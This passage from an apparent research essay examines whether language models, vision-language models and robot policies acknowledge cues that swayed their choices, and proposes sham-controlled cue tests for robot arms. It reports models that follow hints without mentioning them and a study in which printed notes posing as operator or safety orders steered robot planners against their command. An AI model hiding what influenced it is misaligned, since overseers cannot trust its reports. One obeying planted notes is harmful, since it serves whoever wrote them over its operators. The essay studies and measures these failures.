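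For symbols that changed how often it used recursion, Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of its reasoning texts and gave it a role in 25.0%. The rate of false dismissals is probably lower than 71.5%. Tartaglini and colleagues counted a symbol as having an effect if it moved the share of recursive programs by at least 10 percentage points over 20 runs. Gemini's share without an image was 40%, and at that level a symbol with no effect would cross the threshold about half the time by chance. Even a symbol with a real effect of 34 points would leave many runs unchanged, and in those runs the dismissal would be true.

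A model's admission that a cue influenced it can also be false. For symbols that had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4, the model wrote in 74.7% of its reasoning texts that the symbol had determined the approach. Counting admissions alone would make the model look very candid, which is one reason to measure the cue's effect on behavior separately before reading the text.

When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted the image without mentioning it in the prompt, some symbols still shifted GPT-5.4's choices by up to 50 percentage points, but its reasoning texts never mentioned the image. Gemini's left it out 52.3% of the time. This is closer to the robot's situation, since nobody tells the arm to look at the sticker. (Both figures come from summaries of the reasoning, which may have dropped such references.)

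### Naming one cue can hide another

Qwen2.5-VL made 49 polygon errors with both cues present. Its explanations named only the text suggestion in 35 of them, only the image marks in three, both in five and neither in six. If mentioning either cue counts as acknowledgment, the model acknowledged a cue in 43 errors (88%). It mentioned the image marks in eight (16%).

Without a text suggestion, the explanations named the image marks in 4 of 44 errors. They mentioned the marks almost as rarely once the text was added, so nearly all of the apparent gain in openness came from mentions of the text. A single yes-or-no score for acknowledgement would have hidden this. Such a score could also hide an unmentioned cue when a robot's camera sees both a written label and a sticker, if the explanation mentions only the label and a judge marks the whole case as acknowledged.

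The labels look fairly sound. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 responses and agreed on 86% of the image labels and 91% of the text labels. After they settled their differences, the language model that did the labelling matched them on 54 of 55 image labels and all 58 text labels. Judges agreed much less on whether a hint had influenced an answer.

### Not seeing and not reporting

Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they could see the marks. Without that check, we can't tell whether a model that omits the marks from its explanation failed to detect them or detected them and left them out. When the marks and the text cue are both present, a model could have missed the marks and followed the text.

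The 40 silent failures with the image cue alone are a little more informative. The model had answered those scenes correctly without the marks but chose the marked wrong option with them. The marks must have affected most of those answers, so the model detected them in some sense, but it is unknown whether it could have described them if asked. In the cases where it silently resisted the cue, it may not have detected the marks at all.

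One way to check perception is to look at the model's probabilities instead of its explanation. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced pictures with plain black ones and measured how much more probable this made sentences such as "The image is completely black". It tested nine open-weight models on 1,000 questions each. In only 5.6% of cases did the probabilities give too little sign that the model had registered the change. In 28.1%, the model registered the change and its output was affected, but it still made up an answer about a picture that wasn't there. Human reviewers found no sign of the blank image in 80% of those responses, so someone reading only the text could easily have mistaken them for failures of perception.

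A missing picture is much easier to detect than a sticker, so the 5.6% can't be assumed to apply to small cues. Registering a change also doesn't prove that the model used it. The models differed widely too, with Pixtral-12B committing to an answer in 72% of cases and the two Qwen3-VL models refusing in at least 93%.

Even the answer to a direct question may be unreliable when the detail is small. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of photographs that differed in one detail and asked separately whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 16.5% and 37.5%, though some open models were more consistent on the hard pairs. A model that answers yes when asked whether the cup has a sticker may also answer yes when asked whether the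 cup is plain.

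## How is the test built for a robot?

No published study appears to have run the whole test on a robot arm in closed loop, where each movement changes the next camera images, but researchers have tried nearly all of its parts separately, and these can be combined. The experimenter chooses a decision, a cue and a sham, then measures the shift in the robot's actions over many runs. Someone who doesn't know what the robot did codes its reasoning, and a perception probe checks whether the robot could detect the cue.

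### Choosing the decision

In the two-cup example, the right cup can be moved a little nearer so that the arm usually takes it. The left cup is then the known alternative, and a cue pointing to it has plenty of room to increase how often the arm chooses it. If the left cup were nearer, the arm would usually take it anyway, so the same cue could change almost nothing. A few dozen runs without a cue will show how often a policy takes each cup, and they are worth the time because policies have tendencies that nobody intended.

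Either cup satisfies the instruction. The experimenter could instead name one object and put a distractor beside it, so that following the cue is an error. Policies do make this kind of error. *TAG* (2026), which presents a method for steadying robot policies in clutter, found that many failures were well-formed grasps that landed slightly off the target or on the wrong object. Errors matter more in practice, but a strong policy may make so few that there are hardly any explanations to examine. Language models also admitted using incorrect hints more often than correct ones, so a choice between two acceptable cups is probably the harder test of an explanation.

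### Four kinds of cue, each with a sham

| Kind of cue | Cue pointing to the left cup | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor or mark | A bright sticker on the left cup | The same sticker on the table, midway between the cups |
| Object placement | Both cups shifted so that the left one stands where the target usually stood in training | Both cups shifted equally far the other way, so that neither stands there |
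| Instruction wording | "Pick up one of the cups left on the table" | "Pick up one of the cups set on the table" |
| Earlier episode | A record of a previous run in which the robot took the left cup | A record of equal length in which it took a single cup from the middle |

The sham cue should match the real cue in everything except where it points. Samarakoon and colleagues did this for printed notes by putting a neutral message in the same spot as the cue.

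*LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong without a sham, a meaningless mark shown in place of the cue. The researchers drew arrows, captions, highlights and other cues into the camera images of seven VLA policies working on LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, completed the task the cue indicated in 59.8% of runs when it had no instruction, but in none when the instruction told it to follow the cue. A policy that was really reading the cue should have completed at least a few. Many of the scenes probably have one obvious thing to do, and the policy did it. Qian and colleagues warn that such habits may explain some of the behaviour. Running the same scenes with a sham would have shown how much.

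Stickers and old records don't change which cup the arm ought to take, but placement and wording easily can. If the experimenter slides the left cup closer to the hand, reaching for it becomes sensible, so a policy that does so is responding to evidence. In the placement row, the arm's starting position therefore has to move with the cups to keep each reach the same length. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) handled this problem by training a policy on five objects, each of which appeared in only three of five regions of the table, and then testing it on the remaining pairings. The policy had seen every object and every region in training, so the new layouts were no harder to reach and differed only in which object stood in which region.

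The wording cue uses a word with two meanings. In "the cups left on the table", "left" means "remaining", but a policy that has learned to associate the word with leftward movement may still respond to it. Changing "a cup" to "the nearest cup" would not work as a cue because it changes the task. A cue of any of the four kinds should give a careful person who notices it no reason to choose differently.

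The earlier-episode cue works only with policies that take some record of the past as input. The instruction must also keep that record irrelevant to the task, so it should be worded as "pick up a cup" rather than "take another cup".

### Measuring before the two runs come apart

Unlike a language model, which answers a multiple-choice question once, a robot policy acts repeatedly, receiving new images after each action. Within a second or so, the robot arm may be in different places in the cued and sham runs. Any later difference between the runs then mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of the arm's position. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) describes how slight early differences build up through this loop. In its example, the same policy could succeed or fail in the same scene, depending only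 on the random numbers it started from.

The loop also affects the explanation, because once the hand has moved over the left cup, that cup really is nearer. The policy can then correctly cite distance as a reason for continuing, whatever caused the first movement. The test should therefore use the last explanation the policy writes before the arm starts moving toward either cup.

One way to define commitment is as the first moment when the gripper has covered a third of the distance to one cup and is closer to it than to the other. Fixing the rule in advance matters more than the exact rule chosen. Many policies output movements in chunks, such as X-VLA, which outputs 30 steps at a time. The first chunk is a natural unit because the policy generates all of it from the same images.

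A stricter comparison samples actions without executing them. The experimenter saves the simulator's state before the arm moves, renders the scene once with the cue and once with the sham, and samples many actions from the policy for each image. On a real robot, two photographs from a fixed camera would replace the two renders. Both sets of actions then start from the same state, so only the cue or chance can explain a difference between them.

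This open-loop measurement can't show whether a slight lean to the left ends with the robot grasping the left cup or disappears a moment later. Complete runs show that, so the two measurements are best used together.

During a complete run, a cue can also drop out of view. Qian and colleagues kept their cues visible by redrawing them in every camera frame. When they instead made text cards, signs and codes into objects in the simulated scene, the rate at which policies followed them on request fell by 29.0 percentage points. They think this is probably because objects get hidden, look different from other angles or get knocked over. A sticker on a cup can also be hidden once the robot's hand is above it.

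### Measuring the action shift

For a choice between objects, the measure is the excess choice rate:

excess choice rate = p(target | cue) − p(target | sham)

p(target | cue) is the share of cued runs in which the arm reaches for the cue's target, and p(target | sham) is the same share for sham runs. If the target is the left cup and the arm reaches for it in 40% of cued runs and 10% of sham runs, the excess is 30 percentage points.

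A robot should count as "going for" an object if its arm approaches it, even if the grasp fails. A success rate alone could not distinguish an arm that reaches the right object but fails to grasp it from one that heads somewhere else. Emukpere and colleagues separately scored whether the arm ended up holding the instructed object, whether it grasped anything at any point, and whether it finished within 5 cm of the instructed object. With familiar pairings of object and region, SmolVLA, a small open policy, succeeded in 44% of runs and finished near the right object in all of them. With unfamiliar pairings, it never succeeded and finished near the right object in only 2% of runs, but it still grasped something in 31%. For a cue test, the experimenter would also record which object the arm approached instead of the instructed one.

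Counting finished tasks can hide a shift completely. In another of Qian and colleagues' tests, the instruction and the cue called for different tasks, and none of the seven policies ever completed the cue's task. But all seven completed the instructed task less often than they did without a cue, by between 1.8 and 13.3 percentage points. In some of those failures, the arm may have started towards the cue's object and never finished, or the drawings may have got in the way. Recording the first movement, with a sham for comparison, would help separate these explanations.

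Movement itself gives a finer measure than choice. Let u be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the right cup to the left cup, g₀ the gripper's starting position and gₜ its position after step t of the H steps being measured. The average movement towards the left cup is

m = (1/H) · Σ (gₜ − g₀) · u

and the action shift is the mean of m with the cue minus the mean of m with the sham. If the gripper averages 3 cm to the left with the cue and 1 cm to the right with the sham, the shift is 4 cm to the left, even if the arm takes the same cup in both conditions.

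Driving researchers more often use average displacement error (ADE), which normally compares a model's path with a human driver's. Manalu and colleagues used it to compare a model's paths before and after they edited its reasoning. A noisy model's path varies even without an edit, so they also measured how far the path moved after a harmless paraphrase and subtracted that distance, scene by scene. For scale, they also blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. The most effective edit moved it 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, just under a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

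An experimenter could treat a cue the same way, with the sham in place of the paraphrase, but ADE doesn't measure direction. An arm that swerves 3 cm away from the sticker hasn't followed the cue, yet it gets the same score as one that swerves 3 cm towards it. ADE can detect a change, but m is needed to show that the change was in the direction the cue points.

### Random actions and the number of runs

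Many current policies generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps into a smooth movement. The refinement itself is usually not random, so the starting noise is the only thing that varies between runs on the same input, as *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) points out. A reasoning VLA may add more randomness when it samples the words of its text.

The noise's effect can look much like a cue's. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, combined 64 noise samples with 120 scenes and instructions in three policies, and found that a given noise sample tended to push the arm the same way whatever the scene or instruction. Each sample contains a random number for every step of the movement. The noise distribution has a mean of zero, but the average of a finite set of these numbers is rarely exactly zero. With 16 steps, it typically misses by about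 a quarter of the noise's spread. Lee and colleagues show that, if the possible movements follow a normal distribution, the expected push is this leftover average times a positive constant. In the three policies, the direction of the push closely matched that of the leftover average, with mean scores of 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

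An experimenter who runs the cue with five random seeds and the sham with five others might mostly measure differences between the seeds. Using the same large set of seeds in both conditions largely removes the problem. Lee and colleagues also found that reversing the sign of the noise tends to reverse the push, so running each noise sample and its opposite should cancel much of what remains. They also reduced the push with extra training and by subtracting the leftover average before each action, and π0.5's success on a real robot rose from 40% to 68%. However, these changes would alter the policy under test.

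The number of runs needed depends on the size of the shift. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, calculates that 10 runs estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 30 percentage points, and 100 runs to within about 10. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, detecting a difference of 20 points takes 57 matched pairs, which is fewer runs than two unpaired groups would need. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two runs in a pair have different outcomes.

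A graded measure such as m can further reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that measuring a robot's progress on its task distinguished two policies in fewer trials than recording only success or failure. Checking the evidence after each trial and stopping once it was sufficient took up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed plan. These savings apply only to measuring the action shift. Estimating the admission rate from the explanations takes more runs, because only runs in which the arm went for the target count towards it.

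Running one scene more times also can't support a claim about other scenes. Two thousand runs with one red sticker would measure that sticker's effect very precisely, but they wouldn't show whether other stickers have the same effect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes this point about robots handling unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects tried is what matters, regardless of how often the robot tried each one.

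### Reading the text without knowing the action

A reader who knows that the arm took the left cup may well take "the brightly marked cup" as an admission. The people or models that code the text should therefore not see which cup the arm took or whether the run used the cue or the sham. A robot's text often includes the movement itself, so it needs editing first. The experimenter can remove those lines and replace "left" and "right" with labels such as "cup A" and "cup B", assigned at random for each run. Including the sham transcripts provides a check, because their sticker is on the table and favours neither cup. If coders find the sticker cited as a reason for the choice in 5% of sham runs, some of the admissions in cued runs are doubtful too.

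The coders also need a rule for what counts as a reference to the cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues required an explicit mention of the cue itself, so naming the object it marks or repeating the suggested answer was not enough. Under that rule, "the cup with the sticker" counts but "the left cup" doesn't. Placement and wording cues add nothing to the scene that the text could name, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which phrases would qualify. For placement, "the cup in the usual spot" seems a fair example.

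A mention of the sticker can be weak evidence of influence, because the template for embodied chain-of-thought includes an object list, where the policy may list a sticker that had no effect. But the format, introduced by Zawalski and colleagues, also has separate fields for the current subtask, the reason for the subtask, the movement and the reason for the movement. Coders can record mentions in the object list separately from those in the two reason fields, and look for admissions only in the reason fields. The sham runs show how often the policy lists the sticker automatically, because the sticker is in view there too. If the sticker is listed in 95% of runs under both conditions, its presence in the list is no evidence of influence, though it does suggest that the policy can detect stickers.

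Some formats may soon have no field where a policy could acknowledge that a cue influenced it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trained policies on one field at a time and tested them on VLABench, a demanding simulation benchmark. Without extra pre-training, the movement field raised success by 4.1 percentage points from 19.0%, and a gripper-path field raised it by 4.8. The reasoning field lowered it by 1.0, which may be noise. Adding reasoning to other fields sometimes helped, but a developer who wants short text and good performance has more cause to keep the movements than the reasoning.

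### Checking that the robot can detect the cue

A policy that never mentions the sticker may be unable to detect it. To check, testers can show the policy the same image in a new session and ask whether there is a sticker and which cup it is on. They should do this after the run, since asking first would draw attention to the cue. They should also ask the same questions about the sham image and an image with no sticker, to catch a policy that answers yes to everything.

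Qian and colleagues used a longer probe, with four multiple-choice questions, for cues that carry a message. The questions covered whether a cue was present, what it meant, which part of the scene it referred to and what the robot should do. No policy answered all four correctly for more than 17.6% of the cues. OpenVLA-OFT got the first question right only 4.5% of the time, well below chance, so it presumably had trouble answering questions of any kind. π0.5 answered all four correctly for 1.2% of the cues but completed 55.5% of the tasks when told to follow them. Either it used cues that it couldn't report, or it could again work out the task from the scene.

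A wrong answer in words is thus weak evidence that a robot policy missed the cue. The experimenter can instead instruct the robot to pick up the cup with the sticker, move the sticker between the cups from run to run, and count how often the arm goes to the right one. A policy that does much better than chance can detect the sticker and connect it with the word. Failure is less informative, because the policy may never have learned what "sticker" refers to. Passing either the verbal or the movement test doesn't prove that the policy could have mentioned the sticker while choosing a cup, but it makes failure to see the sticker a poor explanation for the omission.

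### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs the cup test 200 times with the sham and 200 times with the cue. These numbers are invented:

| | Sham | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Arm takes the left cup | 20 | 80 |
| Arm takes the left cup and the text names the sticker | not needed | 24 |

The excess choice rate is 80/200 − 20/200, or 30 percentage points. The robot names the cue in 24 of the 80 runs that went left, or 30%. Some of those 80 runs would have gone left without the cue, so 30% may not be how often the robot names the cue when the cue changed its choice.

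If the sticker never deters the arm, every run that would have gone left with the sham also goes left with the cue. In that case, about 20 of the 80 left choices would have happened anyway, and the cue caused about 60. The counts don't show how the 24 mentions divide between these two groups. If all 20 runs that would have gone left anyway name the sticker, 4 mentions remain for the other 60, and if none of them do, all 24 belong to the 60. So between 4/60 (7%) and 24/60 (40%) of the cue-driven choices name the cue.

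The top of this range, 40%, comes from the chance correction that Yanda Chen and colleagues used for language models, which divides the raw 30% by 0.75, the fraction of choices due to the cue. The correction assumes that the text never mentions the cue when the cue didn't affect the choice. That may be roughly right for a remark about a Stanford professor, but not for a template that lists every object on the table.

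The 120 cued runs in which the arm took the right cup can help narrow the range. If the stated reasoning mentions the sticker in 12 of them, the rate is 10% among runs where the cue failed. If the rate is the same in the 20 runs where the arm would have gone left anyway, those runs account for 2 of the 24 mentions, and the share becomes 22/60 (37%). The two groups may differ, so this is an estimate and the original limits still stand.

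All these figures concern acknowledgement. If only 15 of the 24 texts also cite the sticker as an influence, then by the same reasoning the admission rate is between zero and 15/60 (25%).

### If the cue sometimes deters

An unfamiliar sticker might put some runs off the left cup. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what frequencies can establish in this case. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Write p₁ for the choice rate with the cue and p₀ for the rate with the sham. When the experimenter assigns the conditions at random and p₁ is larger, the limits are

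(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.10, the probability that a left choice is due to the sticker lies between 0.75 and 1, so between 60 and 80 of the 80 left choices are due to it. The number is exactly 60 only if the sticker never deters a run from going left. At the other extreme, the sticker deterred all 20 runs that would have gone left and attracted 80 others. All 80 left choices are then due to the sticker, and the stated reasoning names it in 24 of them (30%). This share and those for every case in between fall within the earlier range of 7% to 40%, so that range holds even if the sticker deters some runs.

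Sampling error widens the bounds on the share of cue-driven choices whose stated reasoning names the cue. With 200 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the excess, meaning how much more often the robot makes the cued choice when the cue is present, is roughly 22 to 38 points. If the true excess were 22 points, the cue would account for about 44 of the choices, and the share of those 44 that name it could be anywhere from zero to 55%.

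Separating the runs by scene can tighten the limits. Suppose half of the runs were at each of two tables. At the first table, the arm took the left cup in none of 100 sham runs and 70 of 100 cued runs. At the second, it took the left cup in 20 of 100 sham runs and 10 of 100 cued runs. The totals are the same as before, but now at least 70 of the left choices in cued runs must be due to the cue, and the share of those due to the cue whose stated reasoning mentions it lies between 14/70 (20%) and 24/70 (34%). The sticker also seems to make the arm take the left cup less often at the second table, which the totals did not show. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives general bounds for data divided this way, along with confidence intervals.

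### Why matched seeds help only in part

These counts don't identify which of the 80 runs would have gone left anyway, and collecting more runs wouldn't change that. Each run happens with either the cue or the sham, so its outcome in the other condition is never observed. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone can't determine that outcome, even in a perfectly randomised experiment. A transcript in which the arm takes the marked cup and the stated reason is distance looks like silent cue-following, but it may come from one of the 20 runs where the sticker made no difference.

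Repeating each run with the sham and the same random seed doesn't settle whether the sticker decided the choice, even if the arm now goes right, because the result depends on how the policy turns random numbers into choices. One policy might draw a number between 0 and 1 and go left if it is below 0.10 with the sham, or below 0.40 with the cue. If the 80 left runs were repeated with the same numbers, about 60 would switch. Another policy might also go left below 0.10 with the sham, but go left above 0.60 with the cue. It would have the same choice rates as the first, yet all 80 runs would switch. These results are the two ends of Tian and Pearl's range, and the difference comes from a detail of the program that doesn't affect how often the robot takes either cup.

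Researchers who replay the randomness in language models face the same problem. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) deals with it by assuming a sampling rule that keeps the original word unless the changed input makes some other word relatively more likely. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of rule and distinguishes a counterfactual, which concerns what one particular output would have been, from an intervention on the model. The excess choice rate compares only the results of two interventions, so it doesn't need to assume such a sampling rule.

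Matched seeds are still worth using. The same noise tends to push the robot's arm the same way in different scenes, so pairing runs by seed removes much of the variation unrelated to the cue. In a reasoning VLA, if the random numbers for the text and the action come from one stream, a longer text uses more of them, and the runs with and without the cue then start their actions from different noise. Drawing the action noise separately avoids this.

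Even then, the match is imperfect. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) found that the seeding method and the simulator version both changed measured success rates. For one policy, the paper's evaluation program and the original developers' program produced first images that matched to the pixel, but the two agreed on only 196 of 200 episodes. On a real table, the cup will be a millimetre or two from its previous position. The experimenter should therefore also repeat some sham runs with the same seed and sham, and count how often the arm changes cups even though the setup was meant to be identical.

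## Do robot planners admit following a note in the scene?

The sorting study by Samarakoon and colleagues comes closest to a complete test on a robot task. It has a cue, a sham cue, a measured choice and coded explanations, although the planners only named actions and no robot arm carried them out. The planners usually didn't follow a printed note on the table, but when they did, their explanations almost always mentioned it.

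Each photograph showed a red, a green and a blue basket from above, with plastic fruit already in the blue one and plastic vegetables in the green one. One command told the robot to place a fruit in the blue basket, a second also named the fruit, and a third stated the whole sorting rule and asked for a fruit first. The right answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. A note lay just below the row of baskets. Samarakoon and colleagues wrote 20 notes meant to steer the choice and used a neutral control note that wished the reader a nice day. With three table layouts and ten repeats of every combination, each planner completed 1,800 trials with a steering note and 90 with the neutral one, for a total of 5,670 trials across three planners.

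A planner counted as following a steering note if it chose the item and basket the note specified. The rate was 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. None of them made that choice when the note was neutral. Nearly every choice that matched a steering note must therefore have been due to the note, unlike in the cup example, where some of the runs that went left would have gone left without the sticker.

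The ten repeats add less evidence than ten independent trials would. All the planners ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so many repeats were probably near-copies. The three planners followed notes 1,105 times in total, but these cases could have come from as few as 111 different combinations of planner, note, command and layout.

### Which notes worked

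The notes fell into four categories, and the planners treated them very differently. These rates are averages over the three commands:

| Category of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 72% | 70% | 11% |
| Contradicts the command | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Replaces the sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
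| Labels a place on the table | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that replaced the sorting rule never worked with the first two, shorter commands. With the third, which stated a rule, GPT-4o followed them in 20% of trials and Gemini in 38%. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. An experimenter who tried these notes with only one of the shorter commands would have concluded that they don't influence planners.

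The zero for place labels is harder to interpret because a planner that followed the label may have made the same choice as one that obeyed the command. The blue basket, which was the right answer, stood in the middle of the row in all three layouts. If the note lay under the middle of the row, a planner that took a label to mean the nearest basket would also have chosen blue.

### Followed notes almost always appear in the explanation

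Samarakoon and colleagues searched each explanation for keywords and sorted it into one of three classes: it mentioned the note and complied, mentioned the note and rejected it, or didn't mention it. They found that 99.9% of the followed notes appeared in the explanation, which leaves a single case of silent cue-following among the 1,105. The approximate counts below come from the published percentages:

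| Trials with a steering note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the note | 486 | 529 | 90 |
| Didn't follow it, and rejected it in the explanation | 147 | 376 | 345 |
| Didn't follow it or mention it | 1,168 | 862 | 1,364 |

(About 33 Gemini trials fit none of these rows. The explanation seems to have mentioned the note without rejecting it, but the plan didn't match what the note called for.)

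Because silent cases are so rare, the follow rate is almost exactly the product of two others:

p(follow) ≈ p(mention) · p(follow | mention)

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%. For Gemini it is 0.521 × 0.564, or about 29%, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or about 5%. Qwen mentioned notes less often than the other two and complied with a far smaller share of the notes it mentioned.

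The data don't establish that the first factor measures how often a planner notices the note, although Samarakoon and colleagues treat it as a measure of attention. The prompt asked for a brief explanation, and a planner that follows the command has little reason to mention a note it has disregarded. GPT-4o may have read the note in many of the 1,168 trials where it didn't mention it. The study didn't include a perception probe, which would have helped check this. GPT-4o and Gemini might notice notes equally often and differ only in how much they write about them.

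### Why these explanations mention the cue

Vision-language models that followed a thicker box or marks in a picture usually left the cue out of their reasoning. A note is different because the planner can read it and quote it as an instruction. Models mention text cues more often than image cues, and a note's text is also worded as a reason. In one published example, Gemini fully admits following the note by writing that an operator's instruction overrides the original command. It doesn't need to describe anything in the picture except the note's words to make this admission.

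The task also left the planners with few reasons to give other than the note. Whenever they followed a note, their choice broke the command, and nothing about a banana justifies putting it in the red basket. Language models also had few other reasons to give when they followed an incorrect hint, and they admitted following incorrect hints more often than correct ones.

The kind of note probably matters too. Young found that language models' final answers seldom mentioned the hints the models had followed, even though those answers were as visible to the user as the planners' explanations. Some of Young's hints, such as a leaked grading key, would be awkward to cite as a reason, whereas an operator's order appears acceptable. This fits Balasubramanian and colleagues' proposal that models disclose reliance on a cue when that reliance seems reasonable.

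None of these conditions holds for a sticker on one of two identical cups. But the first command in the sorting study left a similar choice open, because it asked for a fruit without saying which one. If a note made a planner choose an apple instead of a banana, the plan would still obey the command, and "an apple is a fruit" would look like a complete explanation. The planners named the item in every trial, so the data to check this exist, but Samarakoon and colleagues don't report whether the notes changed the choice of fruit.

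### How far the 99.9% can be trusted

The keyword search matched words such as "note", "sign", "override", "despite" and "ignore", along with distinctive phrases from each note. Some of these, such as a phrase naming a basket, can appear in an explanation unrelated to the note. The paper reports no check against human coders. In Young's tests on language models, the scoring method alone could change the admission rate a great deal.

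The mention-and-compliance class also requires only that the explanation refer to the note and that the plan match it, so strictly it measures acknowledgement of the note. In most of these cases the planner probably also admits following it, since nothing else in the scene favoured the wrong basket, but nobody counted admissions separately.

Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the planner reads the note before complying, and the comparison with the neutral note supports this, since the wording of the steering notes clearly changed the choice. The explanation is much weaker evidence of how the planner made that choice, because it comes last in the output. Once a planner has written "green", it has to justify green, and the note is the obvious justification. That explanation is true, but a planner could produce it without any record of why it chose green. Asking for the reasoning first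 would test this, and might change how often planners follow notes as well as how often they mention them.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and each answered from a single photograph. A robot policy running in closed loop would see the note repeatedly, from changing angles and sometimes with its own arm in the way.

### Robot policies with signs but no instructions

Qian and colleagues tested policies that move an arm. Their benchmark contains 1,347 cues for 40 simulated tasks, in eight families: written text, geometric symbols such as arrows, ghost images of an object's future path, pictures of the task, hand gestures, signs, highlights and machine-readable codes. They recorded what the policies did and scored their answers to multiple-choice questions about the cues, but they didn't code any stated reasons. The benchmark can therefore show whether a policy follows a cue, but not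 whether it admits doing so.

When given no instruction, the seven policies completed 32.2% to 60.1% of the tasks that the cues indicated. Qian and colleagues see this as an emerging risk that robots will act on signs nobody authorised them to follow.

That reading depends on what the policies would have done with neither an instruction nor a cue, and the benchmark does not report such a run. Other researchers have run the same simulated tasks without cues, and their results suggest that the scene alone could account for much of the figure.

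The 40 tasks come in four suites of ten. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) used the task files to work out how much the instruction in each suite adds to what the scene already shows. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In Object, each scene has only one task. In Spatial, the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ only in how the objects are arranged at the start. Long has ten tasks across nine scenes.

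A policy trained on these tasks can therefore learn what to do from the scene in three of the four suites. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) measured how well two of the policies in the benchmark manage this, by giving them gibberish or an empty instruction and no cue:

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Spatial | 61–64% | 76–79% |
| Object | 97–100% | 62–72% |
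| Long | not tested | not tested |

With the midpoint of each range and equal weight for each suite, OpenVLA-OFT would complete 43% of all tasks if it failed every Long task and 68% if it succeeded at every one. It scored 59.8% with cues. For π0.5, the limits are 39% and 64%, and it scored 49.7% with cues. Both scores are within the range that the policies could reach with no cue in the picture.

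The result for Long would narrow this down, but the evidence is mixed. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that OpenVLA-OFT did significantly worse on Long with a blank instruction. They report no such drop on Goal, where later tests found a very large one. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a different policy trained without any language fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal but lost at most 11.2 points on any other suite. The cues could have added about 17 points to OpenVLA-OFT's score if it failed every Long task without a cue, but they need not have added anything if it completed about two-thirds of them.

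### Signs that some cues did have an effect

The cues seem to have affected OpenVLA-OFT even though its average score is close to the cue-free range. If it had ignored them and relied on the scene, its score should have been about the same for every cue family. Instead, it completed 83.1% of tasks with highlights and 3.3% with geometric symbols. The first figure is well above the 68% limit, so the highlights probably helped the policy find the right object, unless Qian and colleagues used a version that copes better without instructions. The second is far below what the policy would score with no cue, so the symbols seem to have disrupted it. The overall score of 59.8% combines these effects with the tasks it would have completed anyway.

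The Goal suite could separate following the cue from habit. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies on Goal with an empty instruction, and each completed the intended task in fewer than 10% of episodes. Two of these policies are also in the cue benchmark, π0.5 (4.8%) and MolmoAct2 (5.8%). *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, without an instruction, π0.5 completed some task in 94.0% of Goal episodes but the intended one in only 9.0%. It mostly put the bowl on the plate, regardless of the intended task. If a cue raised completion of the task it points to on Goal to, say, 40%, habit would be a very poor explanation. Qian and colleagues break their results down by cue family but not by suite, so this check needs only a recount of their existing runs.

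### Two zeros that are hard to interpret

OpenVLA-OFT's score of zero when told to follow the cue reveals little about whether it can follow cues. The same policy succeeds on nearly every Object task when the instruction is gibberish, so an unfamiliar sentence shouldn't reduce it to zero there. Ide and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant text from the instructions changed its success by at most 4.4 points in any suite. Either the sentence about following the cue disrupted the policy in a way that gibberish doesn't, or something went wrong in that part of the experiment.

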